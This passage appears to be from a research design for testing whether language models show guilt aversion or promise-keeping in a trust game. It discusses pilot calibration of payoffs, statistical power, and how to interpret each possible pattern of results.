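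When cooperation is near 0 or 100 percent, a treatment can have little visible effect. Differences in the starting rate can also be mistaken for differences in how the model responds to expectations. If a model cooperates in 2 percent of runs without a promise and in about half of runs with one, expectations may seem to matter only after a promise, even if the model was just too far from its threshold to respond to them without one. Researchers can run a pilot experiment to find a payoff that brings cooperation close to 50 percent at the middle expectation. For a trustee with γ = 4, the threshold is 0.1 at a payoff of 14, so it cooperates almost regardless of what the trustor expects, but at a payoff of 30 the threshold is 0.5. The final results should exclude the pilot runs.

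Results from different models should be kept separate, because an average over a promise-keeping model and a guilt-averse one would describe neither. In the repeated games of Shi and colleagues, some models treated announcements as binding and others treated the same announcements as non-binding.

### What each result would leave open

If cooperation doesn't vary with expectations in any form, guilt aversion isn't a strong influence on the model in this game. The experiment could still miss a weak influence, because the margin of error for a difference between two cells of 390 plays each is about seven points even if the plays are independent. The result would also mean little for a model that gave wrong answers when asked what the trustor expected.

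If a model cooperates more after its own promise than after another agent's, whatever the trustor expects, that would be evidence that it keeps promises for their own sake. But it could also be repeating words from its earlier message. Promises that don't name the option, such as "You can rely on me until autumn", would help distinguish these explanations. If the effect disappears when the promise isn't delivered, the model may treat an unread promise as not binding, or it may respond only to expectations that its own promise created. Its responses at 10 and 90 percent would decide between these two explanations.

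Suppose a model responds to stated expectations but not to implied ones, even though it can work out the implied ones when asked. It may be reacting to the wording of the statement, or it may not think about the trustor's expectation unless the prompt mentions it. If the placebo number also has an effect, the experimenter can compare the sizes of the two effects. A rise of 30 points for the real expectation and 10 for the placebo would suggest that the presence of a number explains only part of the response.

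The strongest evidence for guilt aversion would be a model that responds to every form of the expectation but not to the placebo, stops responding when the trustor has nothing to lose, and changes its threshold as predicted. Even then, the model might care about being blamed rather than about the trustor's loss, because she can infer from her earnings what it did. To test this, the experimenter could add a chance that the seedlings die in the model's care, so that the trustor can't tell whether they died or the model sold them. The experiment also wouldn't show how the model acquired the preference, or whether it would keep it when instructed to maximize profit.

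A model that cooperates at every expectation and payoff tested, with or without a promise, would be the hardest to classify. It could be following a rule of always helping, or it could be so sensitive to guilt that no payoff was large enough to make it stop cooperating. If it also gives up 4 credits when the trustor earns 10 either way, guilt can't be the reason.
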